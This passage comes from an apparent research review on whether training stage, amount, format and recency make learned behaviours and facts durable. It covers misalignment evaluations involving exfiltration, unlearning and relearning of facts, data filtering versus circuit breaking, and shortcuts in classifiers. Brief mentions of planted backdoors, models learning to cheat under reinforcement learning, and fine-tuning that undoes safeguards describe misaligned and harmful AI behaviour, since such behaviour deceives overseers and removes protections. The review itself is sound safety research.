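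De la Fuente and Conmy measured the effect as the fall in harmful actions in simulated scenarios about murder and exfiltration (secretly copying information out of a system). Before it learned the philosophy, Qwen3-32B took such actions in roughly 40% to 46% of trials. The later training used generic requests and Qwen3-32B's own answers to them. The percentages are from the worst point in that training, not its end, and each curve comes from a single run, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact sizes.

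The earlier training had also damaged the version without midtraining more. In a separate evaluation before the harmless training, that version answered 46.0% of GPQA questions (a test of graduate-level science) correctly and the midtrained version 56.6%, compared with about 70% for the original model. Harmless training restored these scores as it eroded the philosophy. The version without midtraining had more to recover, and if recovery generally pulls a model back towards its original habits, that version would lose more of the philosophy even if midtraining itself did nothing to preserve it.

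The rest of their work gives some support to this explanation. Including some of Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests in the original SFT prevented most of the damage, and the philosophy also survived later training better. Fine-tuning alone can therefore produce a more durable behaviour than it did in the 88% case.

#### Documents and example answers

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents with example answers as ways of teaching compassion for animals. They trained LoRAs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with about 2,500 items of either kind. The documents were long reports in which research institutions found that attention to welfare led to better results. The examples were questions about animals with compassionate answers. Both models then trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. A language model graded their answers to 26 questions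 on a scale from 0% to 100%:

| Later instruction examples | Taught with documents | Taught with example answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Nearly all of the advantage from document training had disappeared after 2,500 examples, and the small difference after 5,000 was not statistically significant. The abstract emphasises this loss, although the conclusion describes document training as the more robust method. The model trained on documents stayed ahead for longer, but it also started 36 points ahead and lost far more.

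The other model's score rose during training unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of their example answers had lowered it at first. The model may also have learned very little compassion from the examples. In a related experiment, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. If 40.4% is close to what the model would have scored without the examples, there was hardly any learned compassion for later training to remove, and the two methods can't be compared for durability.

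Despite the title, the documents and the examples in this experiment came at the same stage, after Meta's own instruction training of Llama. The result is therefore about format, and it gives no direct evidence on whether behaviours learned earlier last longer.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the effect of the documents faded under SFT in their study but lasted in Tice and colleagues' study. They suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because their model had already learned to follow instructions before it was trained on the documents. But SFT also greatly reduced the compassion scores in another of their experiments, which started from the base version of Llama. The amount of text seems a more likely reason. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, a hundredth of the smallest amount in the other study, and trained only a LoRA.

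In the experiment on the base model, SFT eroded compassion, but RL guided by a general reward model did not. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL disturbs a model's other behaviours less than SFT does. If the experiment had tested only RL, the documents would have looked like a durable way to teach a value.

### Amount, format and recency

The effect of stage is easily confused with the effects of how much text the model read, what form the text took and how recently the model read it. Each comparison controls for some of these and not others:

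| Comparison | Same amount of text? | Same format? | Same time since the model last saw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about AI throughout, or in midtraining only | No, 11 times as much | Yes | Yes |
| Documents about AI in midtraining, or after it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety text from 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm tags in pretraining, or in instruction training only | No | No | Roughly |
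| Philosophy through midtraining and SFT, or SFT only | No | No | Yes |
| Animal documents, or example answers | No, 27 times as many tokens | No | Yes |

Only the comparison in the second row keeps both amount and format fixed. With documents about good behaviour, the later placement led to slightly fewer misaligned answers after post-training (9.4% compared with 13.8%). With documents about bad behaviour, the two placements were practically equal (42.6% and 42.3%). These results show no sign that earlier text is harder to override. The comparison is imperfect because the synthetic documents made up about half of the text in the extra stage but only 1% of midtraining. It also covers only the last tenth of training before fine-tuning, so it doesn't test the effect of text from the first few hundred billion tokens.

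Before post-training, models that had read documents about good behaviour were 36 to 44 points below the baseline. The model that had read them throughout kept 68% of this advantage after post-training, compared with 51% for the model that read them in midtraining and 55% for the one that read them in the extra stage. Some of this difference probably comes from the amount of text, since the first model had read eleven times as many synthetic tokens. The extra stage reached almost the same final rate with far less text, because its effect was larger to begin with.

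The effect of format is the hardest of the three to isolate, because pretraining and midtraining normally use documents while fine-tuning uses conversations, and content varies with format. When Tice and colleagues replaced their scenario documents in midtraining with fiction about kind and loyal AI companions, misalignment fell much less, even though the stories contained more tokens. The scenario documents were closer to the test and spent fewer words on plot and scenery. Even documents used at the same stage can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they instil a behaviour, so any comparison of durability has to start with behaviours of equal strength.

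How recently a model learned a behaviour can matter a great deal, even within one training stage. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers expressing the philosophy of impermanence and about 3,000 of the model's own answers to ordinary requests. When they shuffled the two together, the model took harmful actions in 4% of trials. In an earlier run that put the ordinary answers last, the rate was 41%, about the same as for a model that had never learned the philosophy. The two runs also differed in other ways, but the gap is as large as any that these experiments attribute to stage. This effect should weaken behaviours from pretraining more, because everything else the model learns comes after them. Some of them survive anyway, which is evidence that something protects them, but these designs do not separate the effect of the early stage from that of the amount of text.

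## Unlearning and relearning of facts with different origins

Origin is easier to study with facts than with habits. Researchers can invent a person, choose when and how often she appears in a model's training data, and later ask the model for her birthday. Researchers in machine unlearning (making a trained model forget chosen material) have compared facts learned in pretraining with facts learned in fine-tuning. One group has also trained models on data without the facts.

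### How unlearning works

The forget set contains the material to remove, such as private details or dangerous knowledge, and the retain set contains material the model should keep. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, define ideal unlearning as giving the same result, up to random variation, as retraining from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model after every request costs too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights to minimise a sum of two losses:

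L = L_forget + λ L_retain

In gradient ascent, L_forget is log p(y | x), where x is the question and y is the answer to forget, so lowering this loss makes the answer less likely. L_retain is usually either the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or the KL divergence from the original model's outputs on that set. The coefficient λ sets how much weight retained knowledge gets.

The second term matters because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In the one-logit model used earlier, where p is the probability of the fact, SFT on a different answer pushes the logit down with strength p, and gradient ascent does so with strength 1 − p. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly on a well-known fact, taking about 103 units of time to bring p from 0.99 to 0.5, compared with 5.6 for SFT. It then speeds up and pushes hardest when the fact is almost gone, when it mostly damages whatever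 else depends on the same weights.

Other methods change the first term. NPO (negative preference optimisation) makes smaller updates as the answer becomes less likely. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". RMU moves the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction.

A model can score low on a fact after unlearning and still retain it. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trained a model to refuse questions about an invented author. The average overlap between its answers and the true ones fell from 98% to 1%, but it still gave the true answers an average length-adjusted probability of 0.35. Relearning is a stricter test, because if the model relearns a fact faster than a suitable control model learns it, the fact was hidden rather than erased.

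### Fine-tuned and pretrained facts compared

In another early comparison, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and unlearned 20 of the authors one at a time with five methods. They unlearned 20 celebrities, whom the model knew from pretraining, in the same way. They concluded that entities learned in fine-tuning are more vulnerable during unlearning than those known from pretraining.

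Their evidence is mainly about damage to facts that unlearning did not target. With three of the five methods, unlearning one invented author damaged the other invented authors more than it damaged pretrained knowledge. Unlearning a celebrity caused no such concentrated damage. In the chat version of the model, refusal training on one invented author cut the overlap score for the other invented authors from 98% to 8%, but the score for real authors only from 93% to 78%. The invented authors may simply resemble one another more because they all come from one synthetic dataset, and a refusal learned for one would then spread easily to the rest.

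*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) measured how unlearning affected a model's general ability. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-13B, which answers questions about images as well as text, on 100 fictional people and unlearned 50 of them. They separately unlearned 20 celebrities whom the original model recognised well. Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO all reduced knowledge of the targets in both cases. The model lost at most about 10% of its score on MMBench, a test of general ability with images, when the targets were fictional people, but over 90% when they were celebrities.

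A gap that large can't be attributed to origin without more information about the set-up. Kawakami and colleagues state that they used LoRA to unlearn the fictional people, but do not mention it for the celebrities. If the celebrity runs changed all the weights, that alone could have done much more damage. Such choices made a large difference in their other results. In one comparison, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8 when it could change only the language model, but only to 71.1 when it could also change the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model. And when they unlearned the same 50 fictional people in five batches of ten, the model lost almost all its general ability, although every fact had come from fine-tuning.

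A later paper, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026), matched the two kinds of fact more closely by pairing real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on the synthetic concepts, 40 of each kind, then unlearned both members of each pair with the same settings and tracked how much knowledge remained. Under NPO, knowledge of the fine-tuned concepts collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some methods hardly removed anything and others broke the model.

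Chew and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and acknowledge that full-weight training might behave differently. The experiments on 15 backdoors give a reason to expect this, since the backdoors planted with LoRA were much more fragile. Chew and colleagues also used the same settings for every origin, which is another weakness. They show that RMU clearly beats a KL-based method at a learning rate of 0.00001 but clearly loses to it at 0.00005, and conclude that each method needs its own search for good settings. Each origin could need its own search too.

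#### An argument that pretrained facts must cost more

Chew and colleagues also offer a proof. For a fine-tuned fact, one can return to the weights from before fine-tuning, which removes the fact at no cost relative to that earlier model. For a pretrained fact, they assume that a unit of movement in the weights can lower the model's score on the fact by at most K. Lowering the score by γ then requires moving the weights by at least γ/K. They further assume that moving the weights a distance d costs at least μd²/2 in other knowledge, less a possible gain of at most ε₀d. If ε₀ is small enough, the cost is at least

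μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K,

which is positive. With γ = 2, K = 1, μ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.1, for example, forgetting costs at least 0.8 points of other knowledge.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption about μ, which is that the weights cannot move in any direction that changes only the target fact. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong. The option that removes the fact without other damage also depends on having a copy of the model from just before it learned the fact. Developers could in principle return to such a copy for a fact from late in pretraining as well, though they would lose whatever the model learned afterwards.

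#### Why benchmarks can overstate success

Most unlearning benchmarks for models that handle images fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether a method can remove them. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list work this way, and a sixth also relies on fine-tuning but uses real people. This is convenient because researchers know exactly what the model learned. But unlearning methods largely run fine-tuning in reverse, and a recent, isolated change is probably the easiest kind to reverse. Many benchmarks also test forgetting on the same examples used for unlearning, so a model can pass by reacting to those particular pictures.

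None of the nine methods that Chew and colleagues tested did well on real concepts with new pictures and new wordings. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set cut LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten concepts from 75% to 4%, but also cut its accuracy on retained concepts from 72% to 48%. RMU lowered Qwen's accuracy on the forgotten concepts from 89% to 2% when the question came with a picture, but only from 86% to 84% when the question named the concept in words. Qwen could no longer recognise the landmark or face but retained the facts about it.

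### Frequency and entanglement

Models learn about celebrities and invented authors at different stages of training. Celebrities also appear in far more documents, and those documents connect them to films, cities and other people. Several experiments have varied the last two factors while keeping the stage fixed.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, together with questions about half of the people. A sixth of the biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. The attributes were random, so the frequent people had no more connections to other knowledge than the rare ones. The researchers then applied gradient ascent to questions about attributes such as each person's employer. In the smallest model, the score on those questions fell below 20% for frequent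 and rare people alike. But when the model completed biographies instead, it kept about 20 points more of its score for the frequent people than for the rare ones. The larger models also stopped giving the answers when questioned, while keeping more of the biographies. After refusal training, the biography score never fell below 98% for either group.

The effect also appeared in OLMo-7B, a model with public pretraining data. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred close together in that data. They compared groups of facts whose typical frequencies differed at least a hundredfold. When unlearning did the same damage to the model's other abilities, it weakened the frequent facts less. Even when the model stopped giving the answer to a frequent fact, it still scored at least 99% when asked whether that answer was true. Frequent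 facts in real text also tend to be well connected, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of frequency and connectedness. The experiment with invented biographies separates them better, although the facts repeated more often there were also worded in more varied ways.

Entanglement between facts affects unlearning even when the facts have the same origin. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), all the facts came from fine-tuning. Some models trained on each fact separately, while others trained on passages that combined several facts and later had to unlearn only some of them. The models learned the facts about equally well in both formats, but facts that shared a passage with retained ones were harder to unlearn.

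Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, which have only one training stage. They chose forget sets whose internal representations overlapped little, moderately or heavily with those of the retained images. Every algorithm they tried did worse as the overlap grew. Most also did worse on images that the network had memorised, meaning those it would misclassify if they had not been in its training data. This is compatible with the result on frequent facts, even though classifiers mostly memorise unusual images. A classifier that never saw one ordinary picture of a cat would still recognise it from other cats, so there is little to unlearn. An invented person's birthday can't be inferred from text about other people, so every repetition adds to what unlearning must undo.

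Frequency and entanglement therefore make facts hard to remove when the training stage is the same, and both differ greatly between the facts in all three comparisons of stages. The slower forgetting of real faces and landmarks would be expected even if stage had no effect. Starting confidence probably explains little. In Ma and colleagues' chat model, answers about the invented authors had an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for a sample of pretrained trivia, so confidence alone should have made gradient ascent slower on the invented authors.

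To isolate the effect of training stage, researchers could put facts about some invented people in the pretraining text and facts about others in the fine-tuning data, with the same number of mentions, the same wording and no links to anything else. They would also have to control for recency, for instance by giving all the models the same further training before unlearning. With real facts, they could try to match the two groups in advance by how hard the facts are to unlearn. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) proposes a score for this difficulty, computed from signals inside the model before any unlearning.

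### What brings facts back

The studies that compared facts with different origins measured how fast the facts disappeared, and none reported a relearning test. Their results are therefore evidence that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to suppress, but do not show whether those facts are easier to remove.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested relearning systematically in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They call forgetting catastrophic if it also destroys knowledge the model was meant to keep, and reversible if brief further training restores what the model forgot. For Yi-6B, the forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. One round of gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered the model's accuracy on this set from 79% to between 66% and 71%, and one pass of further training on the set restored it to about 77%.

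With 100 unlearning requests in a row, the outcome depended on the learning rate. These are the results for plain gradient ascent:

| Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
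| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

After unlearning, the model looked ruined at all three rates, but with relearning it recovered completely at the two lower rates and stayed ruined at the highest. A developer who saw only the scores after unlearning could hardly have told these cases apart. However, even before relearning, the internal representations had moved more than ten times as far at the highest rate.

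Xu and colleagues tested relearning on the forget set without a necessary control, a model that had never been trained on that data. Two other findings are better evidence that the knowledge was still there after unlearning. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of the forget set restored performance, and a single round of unlearning barely changed the internal representations.

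Xu and colleagues found one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without catastrophe. They applied gradient ascent only to the most influential weights while also training on the retain set. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell to 28%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. In a second run, forget-set accuracy fell to 38%, and training on half of the retain set raised it to 47%. But the relearning data contained none of the forgotten material in either run, and accuracy on the retain set had also dropped by 10 to 14 points.

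#### Sentence form and topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* challenges earlier evidence suggesting that harmless text restores forgotten facts best when it is about the same topic. The datasets in the earlier work differed in size, so the on-topic text gave the model more updates, and the researchers measured recovery only at the end of training, although it rose and fell along the way. With equal numbers of updates and a measurement at every step, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text in Latin restored the answers about as well as text about Harry Potter.

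A further experiment separated topic from sentence form. A model trained on TOFU's invented authors was made to unlearn ten of them, and the test questions were about their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, worded like the test questions. On a 0-to-1 similarity scale based on the number of changed characters, the second set scored 0.45 against the test questions and the first 0.23. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods.

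This probably happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence's standard wording, not the name. In an answer such as "The full name of the author is ...", most words recur in every answer and only a few state the fact. During unlearning, the model's prediction error rose more on the recurring words. Training on different authors restored the standard wording, and the model then gave the name again. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the error rose about equally on both kinds of words. After 50 steps of this unlearning, training on different authors no longer brought the names back.

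Benchmark facts usually enter a model in a few fixed sentence forms, while a pretrained fact appears in many, and this difference matters when comparing facts by origin. A method could quickly stop a model from producing a fine-tuned fact by suppressing the sentence that states it, and a little text in the same form could restore the fact just as quickly. The fact would then seem easy to remove when tested for unlearning but hard to remove when tested for relearning. All the facts in the TOFU experiment came from fine-tuning, so it does not show whether pretrained facts return in the same way.

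### Facts that never entered the model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared suppressed facts with facts the model had never learned. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents related to biological knowledge that people could misuse. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final stage similar to midtraining. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

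O'Brien and colleagues also suppressed the same knowledge in the unfiltered model after training. They mainly used circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activations on text about the unwanted subject so that they no longer resemble the original ones. On ordinary tests, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models learned none of the missing knowledge from WikiText, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must have survived the suppression. Most relearning experiments lack a control like the filtered models.

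The filtered models also substantially resisted training on the missing subject itself through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas fine-tuning typically undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps. By this measure, the difference between hidden and absent knowledge is very large, but it may be smaller for any single fact. The filter removed a whole field and much related text, so the models also lacked the background that makes a new fact in that field easy to learn. The later training also supplied less than 1% as much text as the filter removed, which was roughly 47 billion tokens if the removed documents were of average length.

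Filtering facts out of the training data also protects only against recall. The filtered models could still use the answer to a question if it appeared in a passage supplied with the question. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

### From facts to dispositions

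A model usually cannot work out a fact it has never read, but it can acquire a disposition without reading about it. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced broad misbehaviour that appeared in none of the training examples, and reinforcement learning can reinforce cheating that nobody demonstrated. Filtering training data has therefore had weaker and less consistent effects on dispositions than on facts, helping slightly in one of the pretraining experiments described earlier and hurting slightly in another.

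Corrective training also differs from unlearning. SFT against a bad habit shows the model what to do instead, while gradient ascent only lowers the probability of an answer. The slow start of gradient ascent on well-known facts is therefore no reason to expect SFT to be slow on a consistent habit. Refusal training is closer to ordinary safety training, and it left the invented biographies almost intact. That is a failure when the goal is to remove information, but a developer trying to remove a habit such as flattery may only need the model to stop flattering, even if it can still describe flattery.

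Frequency and entanglement are more likely to matter for dispositions too, because they act through the weights that different outputs share. Pretraining data contains flattery in many settings, often alongside ordinary politeness, while a planted habit usually comes from a few thousand similar examples. Researchers could test this by planting the same habit in two models with equal numbers of examples, using varied settings for one model and a single setting for the other.

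Results on relearning are the clearest reason not to treat facts and dispositions alike. Suppressed facts can return after training on text that does not contain them, but the broad misalignment that He and colleagues suppressed did not return during unrelated training.

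## Shortcuts and other mechanisms that survive fine-tuning inside a network

Researchers have also looked inside networks to see what remains after a fact or habit disappears from the output. Much of the early work used image classifiers, where the unwanted behaviour is usually reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

In Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this research, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combine photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Nobody labels the background, but using it lowers the training loss. With two equally common classes, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 per image, while relying on a background that is right 95% of the time gives 0.20. The shortcut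 can therefore remove about 70% of the loss before the network has learned anything about birds.

A network learns a shortcut from labelled examples, as it does a planted behaviour, but the labels describe something other than the shortcut. It learns the shortcut because that is an easier way to fit the labels than learning what they describe.

### Fine-tuning on data without the shortcut

Fine-tuning a network on images that do not contain a misleading feature may not stop the network from relying on it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why. If the weights are w, the gradient for an image x with label y is (σ(w·x) − y)x, where σ is the sigmoid. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of a training image to the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so fine-tuning on 2,500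 images can move the weights in at most 2,500 directions and leaves at least 148,028 untouched. If the misleading feature lies in one of the untouched directions, the classifier will depend on it as much as before, however long the training lasts.

This is the same coverage argument that explained why ordinary training can miss a backdoor. It holds only loosely for deep networks, where different images use many of the same weights, so Salman and colleagues tested it. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and trained networks on it. They then fine-tuned the networks on other image collections without the square. Adding the square to a test image still caused errors, though fewer when fine-tuning had changed all the layers than when it had changed only the last. How often the square had appeared in the original training data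 made no clear difference to how well the bias survived.

Natural shortcuts also survived fine-tuning. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and networks trained on it associate yellow circles with that class. These networks still responded to yellow circles after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, an image dataset whose ten classes do not include tennis balls. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not, so the sensitivity came from the ImageNet training.

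The planted shortcut was much easier to correct with targeted data. When Salman and colleagues put the yellow square on fine-tuning images from every class equally, so that it no longer predicted the class, full fine-tuning corrected the bias, but training only the last layer did not fully correct it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, similarly found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct biases inherited from pretraining, often with little loss of performance. A shortcut learned in pretraining can therefore survive a lot of untargeted training and still be easy to suppress with the right examples.

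### Mechanisms and the line between two networks

Two networks can be equally accurate but use different features. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's mechanism by the input changes it is invariant to. A network is invariant to a change, such as a random new background, if the change does not raise its loss. Two networks have similar mechanisms if they are invariant to the same changes. They could still use different neurons, because the definition concerns only how a network responds to altered inputs.

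Lubana and colleagues relate this definition to the paths between networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two networks with low loss, the straight line between them is θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1, and each point on it is a network that can be tested. The line has a barrier if the loss at some point is higher than the same weighted average of the losses at the two ends. A barrier can also arise because the two networks have the same neurons in a different order, so they reorder the neurons to match before testing.

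They conjecture that if a barrier remains after this, the two networks use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. However, networks with different mechanisms can sometimes lie on a line without a barrier.

The experiments used ordinary images with artificial cues added. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicated the class. Networks were trained on data in which some images had this box, then fine-tuned on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, there was no barrier between the networks before and after fine-tuning, and both relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared, and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the box. A large learning rate can also destroy useful features, which defeats the purpose of starting from a pretrained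 network.

The table gives the accuracy of networks that were first trained on data with the box in 60% of images, then trained further in different ways on 2,500 images without it. A network that ignored the box would score about the same in the first three rows and about 10% (chance) in the last.

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last layer only | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
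| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 95.1% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 36.3% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 57.1% | 8.8% |

The ordinarily fine-tuned network had the highest accuracy in the table on images without the box, but a misplaced box made it wrong about three quarters of the time. A developer who tested it only on images without the box would have missed this problem.

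More exposure to the shortcut did not always make it harder to remove. When 90% of the original images had the box, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on replaced pictures at 47%, well below the 83% in the table. When every original image had a box that perfectly predicted its class, fine-tuning changed the mechanism even at a small learning rate. Lubana and colleagues explain that this network had learned nothing it could use on images without the box, so it had to learn new features. A network that has learned both the shortcut and the real features can fit the new data with what it already has. The trend did not appear in a second dataset, where the cue was a picture of clothing joined to the main image.

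The proposed remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, uses the barrier to force a change of mechanism. Its training loss has three parts:

1. The ordinary prediction loss on images without the cue.
2. A penalty that pushes the loss at random points on the line back to the original network towards 1, which creates a barrier. This loss is measured on images with the cue.
3. A penalty on the difference between the network's average internal representation of each class with and without the cue.

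The third part is needed because a barrier makes the new mechanism different but does not ensure that it is the desired one. The remedy worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90% of the original images contained the cue, the repaired network still scored 73% on images with the cue and 29% on images without it.

The comparison also favours the remedy, which trains on images both with and without the cue. Ordinary fine-tuning used only images without the box, so nothing in its data penalised reliance on the box. The table therefore shows a failure of untargeted training, and Salman and colleagues' results suggest that adding boxes in random positions would have helped considerably.

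### Retraining the last layer

A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is the bird feature plus twice the background feature, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird over land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights from 1 and 2 to 2 and 0 raises the score to 2 and corrects the classification, although the network still represents the background exactly as before.

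Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained on Waterbirds are in roughly this situation. They varied how often the background matched the bird and tested each network on normal pictures and on birds against plain grey. The figures are for the type of picture on which the network did worst:

| Background matched the bird in training | Normal pictures | Grey background |
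|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained on images whose background always matched the bird could recognise birds almost perfectly with the background removed. The networks had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of this ability. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, on images that joined a simple handwritten digit to a harder picture. When the digit always predicted the class in training, the networks failed on every mismatched image, but a simple classifier trained on their internal features could often recover the content of the harder picture. The classifier could not do this when the harder pictures were photographs of cars and trucks, so a shortcut can also prevent a network from learning the real features.

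Their remedy replaces the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which every combination of class and shortcut is equally common. This raised accuracy on the type of picture the network classified worst from 75% to 93% on Waterbirds, and from 47% to 88% on a blond-hair recognition task where the shortcut was gender.

Retraining only the last layer suppresses the shortcut without removing it. The earlier layers are unchanged, so putting the old last layer back would restore the shortcut completely. This method is also limited to the features those layers provide. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, and when texture and shape conflict, they go by shape in only 21% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised that to 34%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81%.

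Later work has mostly attributed the success of last-layer retraining to better-balanced data. Earlier studies had found that retraining improved robustness even on data as unbalanced as the original training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) initially suspected that fresh data might undo an effect of long training, in which a network's features for each class can collapse to a single point. However, this collapse did not seem to occur in training of normal length. They also found that retraining gave no benefit when the new data had the same balance as the old, and large benefits when the balance was better. Two methods that appeared to work without information about the shortcut turned out to balance the data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images the network got wrong.

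Shortcuts also operate outside the last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on medical data and found that the networks remained susceptible to shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that encoding the misleading feature and losing the real one each happen across multiple layers. Earlier layers contribute more to encoding the shortcut and later layers to losing the real feature, but the pattern depends on the dataset and the type of network, so no fixed choice of layers to retrain will work everywhere.

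### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argue that fine-tuning seldom does much to alter the abilities a language model learned in pretraining. They think it usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, that changes how the model uses those abilities.

In one study, researchers pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. In one setting, 99.9% of the counting examples involved the letter a and 0.1% the letter b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could use its existing ability to count a as a shortcut, adding one to get the right answer. It did well on strings with this pattern but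 badly on strings without it.

Two kinds of internal evidence indicated that the model retained its old ability to count a's after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored much of this ability and damaged performance on the new task. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) could also still predict the number of a's. The deletion is stronger evidence than the probe because it changed the model's behaviour.

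Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a* again. If the model had already learned to count *b* reasonably well in pretraining, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the setting where *b* was rare, it took about 3,000 steps. A control model pretrained to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*. The saving was therefore smallest in the setting with the clearest evidence of a wrapper.

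They also tried to remove an ability from models that write simple English stories. Some models had learned to write plot twists, and they fine-tuned these models in several ways to discourage twists. The table shows results for the method that suppressed twists best, at two learning rates, as the models relearned to write them. The control was never trained on stories with twists.

| Model | Before relearning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
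|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three started at the same rate, so this is a fairer test of relearning than most. The suppressed models were ahead by 13 to 37 points through the first 300 steps, but the control had caught up by step 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only about 16 stories. The training loss is less noisy and supports the same conclusion. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

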